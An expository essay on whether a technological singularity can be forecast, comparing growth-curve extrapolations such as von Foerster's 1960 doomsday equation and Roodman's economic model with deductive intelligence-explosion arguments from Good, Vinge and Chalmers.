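# Can a technological singularity be forecast? Deduction, induction and the predictability of breakthroughs

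## What is being forecast: dated events, trends and discoveries

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which machines take over technological progress from people and greatly speed it up. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism, machines that design better machines. An essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word into wide use in 1993. Some writers have since predicted dates for the singularity, from 2021 to 2045. Others argue that it will come but do not say when, and still others hold that nobody can know this in advance.

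Much of the disagreement about a technological singularity concerns forecasting rather than machines. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but no doctor can name the year in which the common cold will be cured. To judge a forecast of the singularity, it helps to know whether the event is more like an eclipse or a cure.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" and found three main groups among them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Another meaning comes from mathematics, where a formula can go to infinity at a definite date, though Sandberg thought that few people, if any, believed in this one literally.

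In its broadest sense, the singularity means accelerating change. People use technology to make more technology, so change speeds up until it transforms all of human life. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity this way in 2005, in a passage that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces. He called it a future period, so any single date for it depends on how fast change must be to count as the singularity.

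An intelligence explosion is narrower because it specifies a cause, AI systems improving AI systems, with each generation faster than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated Good's loop of machines designing better machines as the core sense of "singularity". He distinguished it from a loose sense, rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

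*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) stressed a point at which people must discard their models of the world because greater-than-human minds drive events. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, illustrated the strong version of this claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it will move, a person must play at its level. This limits forecasts of what happens after the transition, which is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether anyone can forecast the transition itself.

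An exponential curve, however steep, never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, because it has a finite value on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, and a formula such as x(t) = 1/(T − t) goes to infinity as t approaches T. Chalmers repeats an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so under these assumptions infinitely many doublings would take only four years.

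Chalmers points out that physical limits prevent any real computer from doing this. Sandberg therefore reads a finite-time blow-up as a sign that the model stops being valid and some other process takes over near that date. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton describes a precedent from physics, in which an early model of the atom led to a singularity. Physicists concluded at once that the model was wrong, and over the next few decades they worked out quantum theory, which has no such singularity. A blow-up date calls for similar caution, since it may mark a real change of regime or only reflect a poor formula.

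Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the three main ideas about the singularity support each other, while the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that nobody can predict what such minds will do and the claim that progress will stop following its old trend once those minds do the research.

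The vagueness of the word "singularity" began to matter in practice by 2026, when prominent people started announcing that the event had arrived. *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 news article by Shivam, compared several of their remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that we were already in it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions and found that the world met none of them.

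*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is more explicit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that researchers had long forecast a time when AI systems would speed up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun. Clark has an obvious interest in the matter, but his claim is at least intelligible, and it could be true even if a self-sustaining loop of machine improvement is still years away. In a related comment that Shivam reports, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Altman himself had recently suggested that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

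What counts as evidence also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. An argument from long-run curves requires the accelerating-change sense, and its strongest form also requires the blow-up. An argument from premises about intelligence requires the intelligence-explosion sense, and could succeed even if every historical curve were flat. Sandberg thought that historical growth data could probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting a curve to the past assumes that the process has already begun. People who think breakthroughs are unforeseeable also rely on a prediction horizon, but they place it before the event, while Vinge places it after.

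### Three kinds of target

Physics, law or agreement fixes the date of a scheduled event in advance. Physics also determines the outcome of an eclipse, so an astronomer can predict to the minute when the Moon's shadow will reach a given town. The law sets the date of an election but not the winner, so a forecaster only has to predict the result. The forecaster can learn from many past elections, and the count will show on a known evening whether the forecast was right.

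With a trend, the forecaster knows the path within some error, but a modest error in the growth rate produces a large error in the date when the trend will reach a given level. Suppose a town of 40,000 people has grown by 2% a year for a generation. Its council can plan next year's school places with confidence. If growth continues at 2%, the town will pass 50,000 in about eleven years, but at 1% it would take about twenty-two years, and at 3% about seven and a half.

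Passing 50,000 people makes the town a city only if somebody has defined a city by its population. Similarly, a curve of computing power or economic output can be used to date the transition only if reaching some level on that curve brings the transition about, and the curve alone cannot show that it does.

The timing of a discovery depends on when somebody has the idea. Doctors can describe a cure for the common cold well enough to recognise one, but they cannot say whether finding it will take three years or sixty. Sometimes nobody can even describe the discovery in advance. People did not expect X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, because they had no concept of them.

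The transition is not a scheduled event, and Vinge treated it largely as a trend. Computer hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve", most of his routes to superhuman intelligence depended on hardware, and he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But he also expected the software to involve many false starts and thought the final trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, which sounds much more like a discovery. Chalmers leaned further towards this view in 2010, arguing that the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, that nobody had come close to them, and that hardware curves were therefore a poor guide. The two accounts are compatible if hardware makes the necessary components available but somebody must still discover how to combine them. A forecast date would then be subject to both error in the trend and uncertainty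 about the discovery.

### How long to wait for a discovery

The basic tool here also describes radioactive decay. The hazard rate h is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that h is constant, and let S(t) be the chance of still waiting after t years. In each short interval dt this chance shrinks by the fraction h dt, so dS/dt = −hS and S(t) = e^(−ht). The chance of success within t years is what remains:

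P(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

Setting P to one half gives the half-life, t = ln 2 / h, or roughly 0.69/h. If many open problems have the same hazard rate, we should expect researchers to solve half of them in that time.

Let the rate h be 5% a year. The half-life is then 13.9 years, and the chance of success is 39% within ten years, 63% within twenty and 92% within fifty. The average wait is twenty years, longer than the half-life because a few waits are very long. There is a 5% chance that success comes within about a year and a 5% chance that it takes more than about sixty. Because h is known exactly in this example, none of this spread comes from uncertainty about the rate.

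If h is constant and known to be 5%, ten years without a result do not make the discovery overdue or shorten the expected wait. The chance of success in the next ten years is still 39%, and the half-life, counted from the end of those ten years, is still 13.9 years.

In practice forecasters have to guess h, so a decade without success does tell them something about how hard the problem is. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a problem is fairly easy, with h at 9%, or hard, with h at 1%. The average is again 5%. The probability of ten years without success is e^(−0.9), about 0.41, if the problem is easy, and e^(−0.1), about 0.90, if it is hard. After such a decade, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, puts the probability that the problem is easy at 31% and that it is hard at 69%. The estimated rate drops from 5% to about 3.5% a year,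 and the chance of success in the coming decade drops from 34% to 25%.

In 1993 Vinge conceded an old complaint about AI, that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Someone certain of the hazard rate could disregard those years without a breakthrough. But nobody is certain of it, so forecasters should have lowered the probability they gave to the nearer dates, though in the example ten years without the event reduce the chance by only about a quarter.

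A constant rate is the simplest assumption, but it is often wrong. More researchers, better instruments or a partial result can raise h, and the formula must then use the hazard added up over the whole period instead of ht. If cheaper computing raises h every year, for example, the trend makes a discovery steadily more likely but doesn't determine its date. Estimating h requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. Mathematical conjectures are a natural choice because they are precisely stated and the wait for a solution has a clear start and end. For a discovery that nobody can yet describe, it is much less clear which past cases are similar.

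### Why a date needs data

Deduction derives a conclusion from general premises. The conclusion must be true if the premises are, so it is only as certain as they are. Chalmers, for example, uses AI+ to mean an artificial intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one that exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++.

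Induction extends a pattern from past cases or past data. Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 is mostly inductive. He reasons that because hardware has improved steadily for decades, it will go on improving, and superhuman intelligence will follow. A critic can accept every data point and reject the forecast without contradiction.

Chalmers's premises contain no years. In a fuller version he adds "before long" and "soon after", which he openly stipulates to mean within centuries and within decades. This doesn't weaken his argument, since he wants to know whether superintelligence will come at all. But nobody can deduce a date from such premises without adding a measured quantity. Astronomers likewise need the observed positions of the Earth and the Moon to deduce the time of the eclipse, because the laws of motion alone would fit any date.

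A 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg restates, illustrates this dependence. A larger community of human and machine researchers makes computing power cheaper at a faster rate, and cheaper computing buys more machine researchers. The equations go to infinity at a finite time. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, the same equations put that time at under five years when spending on AI is 1 in the model's units, about eleven years when it is 0.1, and a little over twenty-one when it is 0.01. These years are counted from when machines reach nearly human ability, a date the model does not predict.

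There are three competing views on how much anyone can know about the transition beforehand. The first is that long-run trends point to a date. The second is that the transition follows from premises about intelligence, regardless of those trends. The third is that it depends on decisive breakthroughs, which nobody can foresee.

They part on four questions:

- Do curves from the past still hold as the transition approaches? A forecaster who reads a date off a curve needs them to, whereas a believer in the intelligence explosion expects progress to leave its old curve.
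- Does each gain in research ability yield enough further progress to keep the loop speeding up? The deductive argument depends on it.
- Is a decisive idea still missing, and if so, can anyone estimate how soon such ideas arrive? Those who think breakthroughs unforeseeable answer yes to the first half and no to the second.
- Would anything measurable change early enough to tell a near transition from a distant one? Vinge expected visible symptoms, among them the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, and still thought that the event itself might come as a great surprise.

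## The view that long-run growth curves point to a date

The human economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings surely took millennia. Growth that keeps speeding up in this way can have a blow-up date, which a forecaster can estimate from the data.

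The argument has support beyond the fit of the curve. The acceleration continued after the fall of Rome, the Black Death and two world wars, so it doesn't seem to have depended on any single empire or invention. It also has a plausible cause, since more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the world support more people. Growth has slowed before, and Roodman notes that each earlier slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. Sceptics who expect the pattern to stop this time should therefore be able to explain why.

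### The doomsday equation

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. The paper was about population rather than machines, but it is an unusually clean test of using growth curves to predict a date, because it gave a formula and the predicted date has now passed.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can form ever larger coalitions against natural hazards, so a bigger population may be better at feeding itself and keeping its members alive.

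Let N be the number of people and a the yearly growth per head, meaning births minus deaths divided by the population. Then dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, N grows exponentially. The three authors instead let a rise with the population:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t)

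The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the date t₀. The left-hand side can reach zero only if N becomes infinite. If τ stands for t₀ − t, the number of years left, and K for the constant (k/a₀)^k, the solution is

N = K/τ^k

The growth rate per head is k/τ, and the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ. When k is close to 1, the population doubles in about half the time left. With fifty years left, it is growing at 2% a year and doubles in twenty-five years, and with ten years left, it is growing at 10% a year and doubles in five.

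Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted them best. The value of k was 0.990 ± 0.009, and t₀ was 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, which gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%, a small error for two thousand years of patchy records. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

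"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also estimates that Charlemagne, making the same calculation with the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts its own margin at about ten years, because it extrapolates only 4% beyond its last data point.

That 4% is measured in calendar years, which makes the extrapolation look smaller than it is. In the formula, the population doubles a little less than five times between the year 0 and 1958, the period covered by the data, and infinitely many times between 1958 and t₀.

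The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being (N = 1) about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and his colleagues reported this result and said that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, but they did not apply the same caution to the last few decades before t₀.

### How the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates of world population.

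| Year | Years left (τ) | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 39.87 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 16.87 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 1.87 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In 1987 there was good reason to be impressed by the equation, which had been more accurate during the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

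The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to the doomsday date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, wrote that the population was still ahead of schedule at the halfway point, which he placed in 1994. The two accounts hardly conflict, since the curves for actual and predicted population crossed at about that time and took some years to separate visibly.

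The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the total population did. Roodman says that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak at about 2.3% in 1963. Under the formula, growth should have been 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% by 1980 and 53% by 2025. The actual rate was therefore too low by 1980 at the latest. The total stayed above the curve for more than another decade only because the population had previously grown faster than the formula required.

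Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Contraception spread, more women went to school and took paid work, and families moved to cities. People went on having ideas and producing more food, but the extra output no longer increased the population at the old rate. Larger populations may still have produced more ideas, even though the link from ideas back to population had broken.

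The forecast fails even when its error range is taken into account. The range runs until the middle of 2032, so the passing of 13 November 2026 does not by itself settle the matter. But moving t₀ to the end of that range, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 25 billion people for 2025, three times the real number. The ±5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed t₀, assuming the equation was right, and could not include the chance that the equation would stop applying.

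Von Foerster and his colleagues made the infinite population conditional, in the line under their title, on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported several more conditions in 1960, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. In 1962 the three researchers published a further note in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection usually means working out what follows from an assumption, while a forecast also claims that the assumption will hold.

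As a projection, the doomsday equation was correct and still is. But the 1960 paper also said "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations, which sounds like a forecast even if the authors were partly joking. They also hoped to prevent the outcome, and proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its value at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly without any such mechanism.

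The distinction is little help to somebody who wants to date the transition. A projection remains true whatever happens, so by itself it is no basis for expecting the event at a particular time. The date is informative only if the condition holds, and two thousand years of data could not show that it would hold for another sixty-six years.

### Other curves through the same history

Even if growth had continued, the date would have been less certain than the 1960 error range suggested, because different formulas can fit the same past data. In *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, setting k = 1.17 and doomsday around 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit by eye. A slightly larger exponent thus moves the date by more than seventy years.

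How long population growth has followed a hyperbola is also in doubt. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reanalysed population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, with a time constant of about 3,000 years, and then gradually sped up. It followed a simple hyperbola only from about 1700. In a simple hyperbola, 1 divided by the population falls along a straight line, so extending the line to zero gives the singularity date. The data after 1700 give 2030.

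Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. If he is right, the curve is supported by three centuries of data rather than twenty, and its cause began at a particular time and could end. In the twenty-first century, 1/N has departed from the straight line. Yakovenko fits this departure with another formula, which replaces the infinite population in 2030 with a finite peak in the same year. The United Nations projection that IBTimes UK reports puts the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. The disagreement should be fairly easy to settle within a decade or so.

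### From population to output

The obvious fix is to replace population with output. People now have fewer children as they grow richer, but they still invest some of their wealth in research, so output may be a better measure of the capacity to innovate. Roodman, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, estimated gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, or 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

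Roodman wanted to know whether the blow-up was an artefact of fitting a smooth curve to a bumpy history. He therefore built a stochastic model in which chance events push output up or down and each push affects everything that follows. Growth can still speed up as the economy gets larger, but the explosion comes by 3000 BCE in one simulated history and has not come by 5000 CE in others.

Randomness made little difference to the long-run result. When Roodman started his simulations from the economy of 2019, the probability that output never goes to infinity was about 1 in 10^69. The median year in which it did so was 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median was 16 years either way. He does not believe output can be infinite, and regards it as a paradox that such a good description of the past implies an impossible future.

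The calculation accounts for the randomness of history and the difficulty of estimating the model's constants but, as Roodman says, not for uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. The population forecast failed because its model had the wrong structure. The probability of 1 in 10^69 holds only if the equation is right, and nobody should be anywhere near that sure of an equation for the world economy.

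He also tested the model against history. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated many futures and checked where the real value fell among them. If the model were right, the real values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while the four values since 1990 were all low. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier pattern implied, and it has grown more slowly and steadily in recent decades.

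Growth since 2019 has also fallen short of the forecast. Roodman also draws a smooth curve that blows up in 2047, with output at $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. These two values imply that output is proportional to about 1/τ^1.79, where τ is the number of years left until 2047. The economy should then have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026, but actual growth has averaged roughly 3%. The population forecast's growth rate was likewise too high well before its totals diverged from the actual ones. However, a random model allows for some slow years, and a new fit would presumably just give a later date.

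### Why standard economics can produce a blow-up

Roodman also showed that the accelerating curve has a basis in ordinary economic theory. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double the first three. They now have two copies of the old economy, so output doubles. If technology never changes, this can repeat, and output grows exponentially, doubling every generation.

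If investment also doubles technology, each copy of the economy produces twice as much, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much output to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. It grew fourfold, then ninefold, and would grow forty-nine-fold in the following generation.

Technology has this effect because many people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer can plough with a tractor at a time, but every farmer in the world can use a better planting method. An idea therefore raises the productivity of everything else, including the research that leads to more ideas.

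Economists have usually kept this loop out of their models. In the 1950s, Robert Solow's model produced steady growth because he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how rich a society is. He objected to models of explosive growth because a quantity may eventually exceed any bound without doing so "before Christmas". Roodman replies that richer societies do spend more on research, and that including this in a model normally produces explosive growth under broadly plausible assumptions.

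This helps the inductive case, but the same mechanism can also produce decline. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated world took off and then collapsed. He also points out that new methods take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. He concludes that the long-run system is unstable. If past patterns continue, he expects some sort of economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he doesn't treat 2047 as a prediction.

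### How AI could close the loop again

For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that this loop broke when population growth slowed. Industrial machinery made up for some of the lost growth, but it didn't turn wealth into more minds. AI might, because a company could buy computers and run AI researchers on them.

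In the restored loop, output would pay for chips, the chips would run AI researchers, the researchers would find better methods, and the better methods would raise output. Copying a program takes only hardware and electricity, whereas children take about twenty years to become researchers, and people may prefer to have fewer of them. On this account, the slow growth since 1990 is not evidence against a later explosion, because slow growth is what one would expect while the loop is broken.

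The claim is coherent, and it explains the population forecast's failure better than a pause in the trend does. But it depends on two conditions. The machines must be able to do all the essential parts of research, because otherwise the work left to people will slow the rest. Research must also yield enough further progress to keep the loop going, which is the central issue for the deductive argument.

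The prospect of machine researchers also undermines the old dates. The constants in von Foerster's equation measured how quickly people turned knowledge into more people, and those in Roodman's model describe an economy run by human beings. A loop run by machine researchers would have different constants and would start whenever such machines became available. If output did explode in 2047, the old curve would have been right mostly by luck. A forecaster needs to know when machines will be able to do the research, and past growth in output cannot show that.

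### Dates from computer hardware

Several writers tried to estimate this missing date from the price of computing. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the reasoning most clearly in his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He began with the retina, a part of the nervous system, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. These programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second.

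The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by this ratio and got 10^14 instructions a second for a whole brain. He then extended the trend in computing costs and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. His hardware forecast held up well. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could perform more than 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are only roughly comparable to his instructions.

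An exponential trend is useful for this kind of forecast because even a huge error in the target moves the date only moderately. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date by about five years. Vinge, whose own forecast relied largely on the hardware trend, described in his 1993 essay a workshop from the previous year at which such estimates differed widely. Most participants agreed with an earlier estimate by Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At eighteen months per doubling, those two views imply dates of about 2007 and 2042.

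So people who disagreed by a factor of ten million about the brain's computing power would have disagreed by only thirty-five years about the date. This makes the method look robust, but only for predicting when the hardware will exist. The cheap hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time, with that 2022 graphics card, but a human-level mind did not arrive with it.

Ray Kurzweil made the most famous forecast of this type in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that computing improves faster than exponentially, because the doubling time has shrunk from about three years in 1900 to about one year by 2000. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and chose 2045 as the date of the singularity.

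Kurzweil chose 2045 because of the level of computing he expected by then. It is not a blow-up date, since his curve remains finite in every year. He supposed that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second in the mid-2040s, about as many as ten billion human brains perform. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on such machines, each year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to match the total capacity of living people in the early 2030s, but he did not count that as the singularity because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

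The same curve thus gives a date in the early 2030s or in 2045, depending on how much computing Kurzweil thinks is enough. He may have good reasons for his choice, but they come from his view of what machines will do with the computing rather than from the curve. There is a good deal of measured evidence on the separate question of how reliably such curves can be extended.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

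The economist Robin Hanson accepted the acceleration but doubted that it was smooth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of world product with three successive modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a roughly constant interval, which he estimated at about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

Farming grew about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry about 144 times faster than farming. If another transition brought a similar increase, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson concluded that a new mode of growth with a doubling time of about two weeks or less might appear within the next century, though he said the evidence for this was weak.

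The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is a fitted value that the world economy has never reached. In Roodman's figures, output doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. Applying the same ratios to nineteen years gives a new doubling time of four to seven weeks. That would still be an astonishing change, and the difference from Hanson's estimate hardly matters because he had only two ratios to work with.

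His model also gives a rough idea of when the change might come. Each earlier mode expanded world product by a factor of a few hundred before the next one began. On Roodman's figures, output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. If it then doubled every nineteen years, it would reach two hundred times its 1820 level in about 2038 and four hundred times in about 2057. This assumes that industry began in 1820, that modes end after a typical amount of growth, and that two past modes are enough to show what is typical.

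Hanson's picture fits some of the evidence better than a smooth curve does. Roodman found a run of surprisingly high values in the nineteenth century and surprisingly steady growth since 1990, as one would expect if a new mode took hold and then settled down. But if Hanson is right, we can't learn much about the next transition from the present trend, just as a farmer in 1600 could have learned little about steam engines from past harvests. Hyperbolic growth speeds up visibly for decades before the blow-up, whereas growth in Hanson's sequence can be perfectly steady until shortly before the change.

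### Which past cases to count

Hanson placed the transition in the reference class of great accelerations in economic growth. In a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a contributor writing as taw instead compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. Religious and political movements have announced such a world many times, and taw put their success rate at zero.

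A record of failure doesn't make the probability of success zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n trials. After a hundred failed prophecies, the estimate is 1 in 102, or about 1%. This is still very low, and the comparison has some force, because people do seem drawn to stories in which history will end or be redeemed in their lifetimes.

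But the success rate of zero depends on who is included in the class. Anyone who said in 1800 that steam power would transform human life was also predicting a new world, and was right. Including such people would raise the rate above zero. If taw excludes them because they had an economic argument instead of a revelation, believers in the transition can ask to be excluded for the same reason.

Even within Hanson's class, the estimated chance of another transition in the next century depends on whether one counts by centuries or by doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years, or 20,000 centuries, give a chance of about 0.01%. In doublings, hunting and farming each lasted about eight, and industry has had between six and seven so far, which makes two transitions in about twenty-three doublings. At nineteen years per doubling, a century contains a little over five doublings, and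 a constant hazard rate gives a probability of about 37%. The second estimate is more than three thousand times the first, although both use the same two transitions.

One reason to prefer doublings is that growth may lead to new modes by producing inventions, in which case a century with five doublings has far more opportunities for a transition than a century of the Stone Age. But two examples are too few to establish that this is what causes transitions.

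Yudkowsky made a more general objection in two posts, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) and *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He agreed that past cases are the best guide to how long a familiar kind of task will take, since the next case has much the same causes as the earlier ones. But when an event has no close precedents, he argued, each side can pick the class of past cases that suits it and declare the argument over. The forecast then depends entirely on the choice of class, so people have to argue about which similarities matter, and in his view that means examining the causes of the event itself.

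Hanson could fairly reply that people deceive themselves when they argue about causes, and that a rough class at least limits what they can talk themselves into. The doomsday equation gives some support to both sides. It had a causal explanation and a curve that agreed with it for two thousand years, but parents still began to have fewer children. Yet anyone who noticed that change in the late 1960s, and understood its effect on the loop, could have rejected the date of 2026 decades before the population fell behind the curve.

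## The view that an intelligence explosion can be deduced

People who distrust growth curves can still argue for the transition using premises about intelligence. Their argument doesn't need data on population or output, so a failed forecast date such as 2026 doesn't affect it.

### Good's argument and Vinge's steps

I. J. Good set out the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

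Much of this is sound. Suppose that the first such machine, M1, is the best that people can design. Since M1 is a better designer than people are, its own best design, M2, is better than M1. If M2 is in turn a better designer than M1, it can design a machine better than M2. The same reasoning applies to M3 and every later machine, so the improvements never end.

But machines can keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. If M1 scores 1 on some scale of ability and its successors score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each machine is better than the last but none reaches 2. Good's premises imply that the machines keep getting better. An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, which his definition doesn't guarantee.

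Good also thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. They did not, but this does not refute his argument, which concludes only that an explosion will follow if somebody builds such a machine. His forecast for the twentieth century was a separate judgement about technology.

Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, restates Vinge's essay of 1993 as three steps:

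- A: People build computers of at least human intelligence, say within a hundred years.
- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they far exceed people.
- C: This transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Vinge supported step B with an analogy. People can imagine the results of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. He expected machines that run such simulations much faster to bring a comparable jump, and to create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". The shortening time scale is an addition to Good's argument, which requires each machine to be better than the last but not quicker to build.

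He also argued that if step A is possible, competition would make it very hard to prevent. Automation offers such large economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

### Chalmers's premises and the defeaters

David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010. The full version's premises are that AI of at least human intelligence will exist before long, that it will lead soon after to AI+ (more intelligent than any human), and that AI+ will lead soon after to the far more intelligent AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters".

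Chalmers argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it too.

To get from AI to AI+, he assumed that people will create AI by an extendible method, one that they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Building a computer program that learns is probably extendible. Emulating a brain may not be, since a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

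The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the eighth is more than twice as capable as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase always stays below a quarter.

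A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers mentioned disasters, a lack of desire to continue, and active prevention. Public opposition is one such defeater. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that local resistance stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

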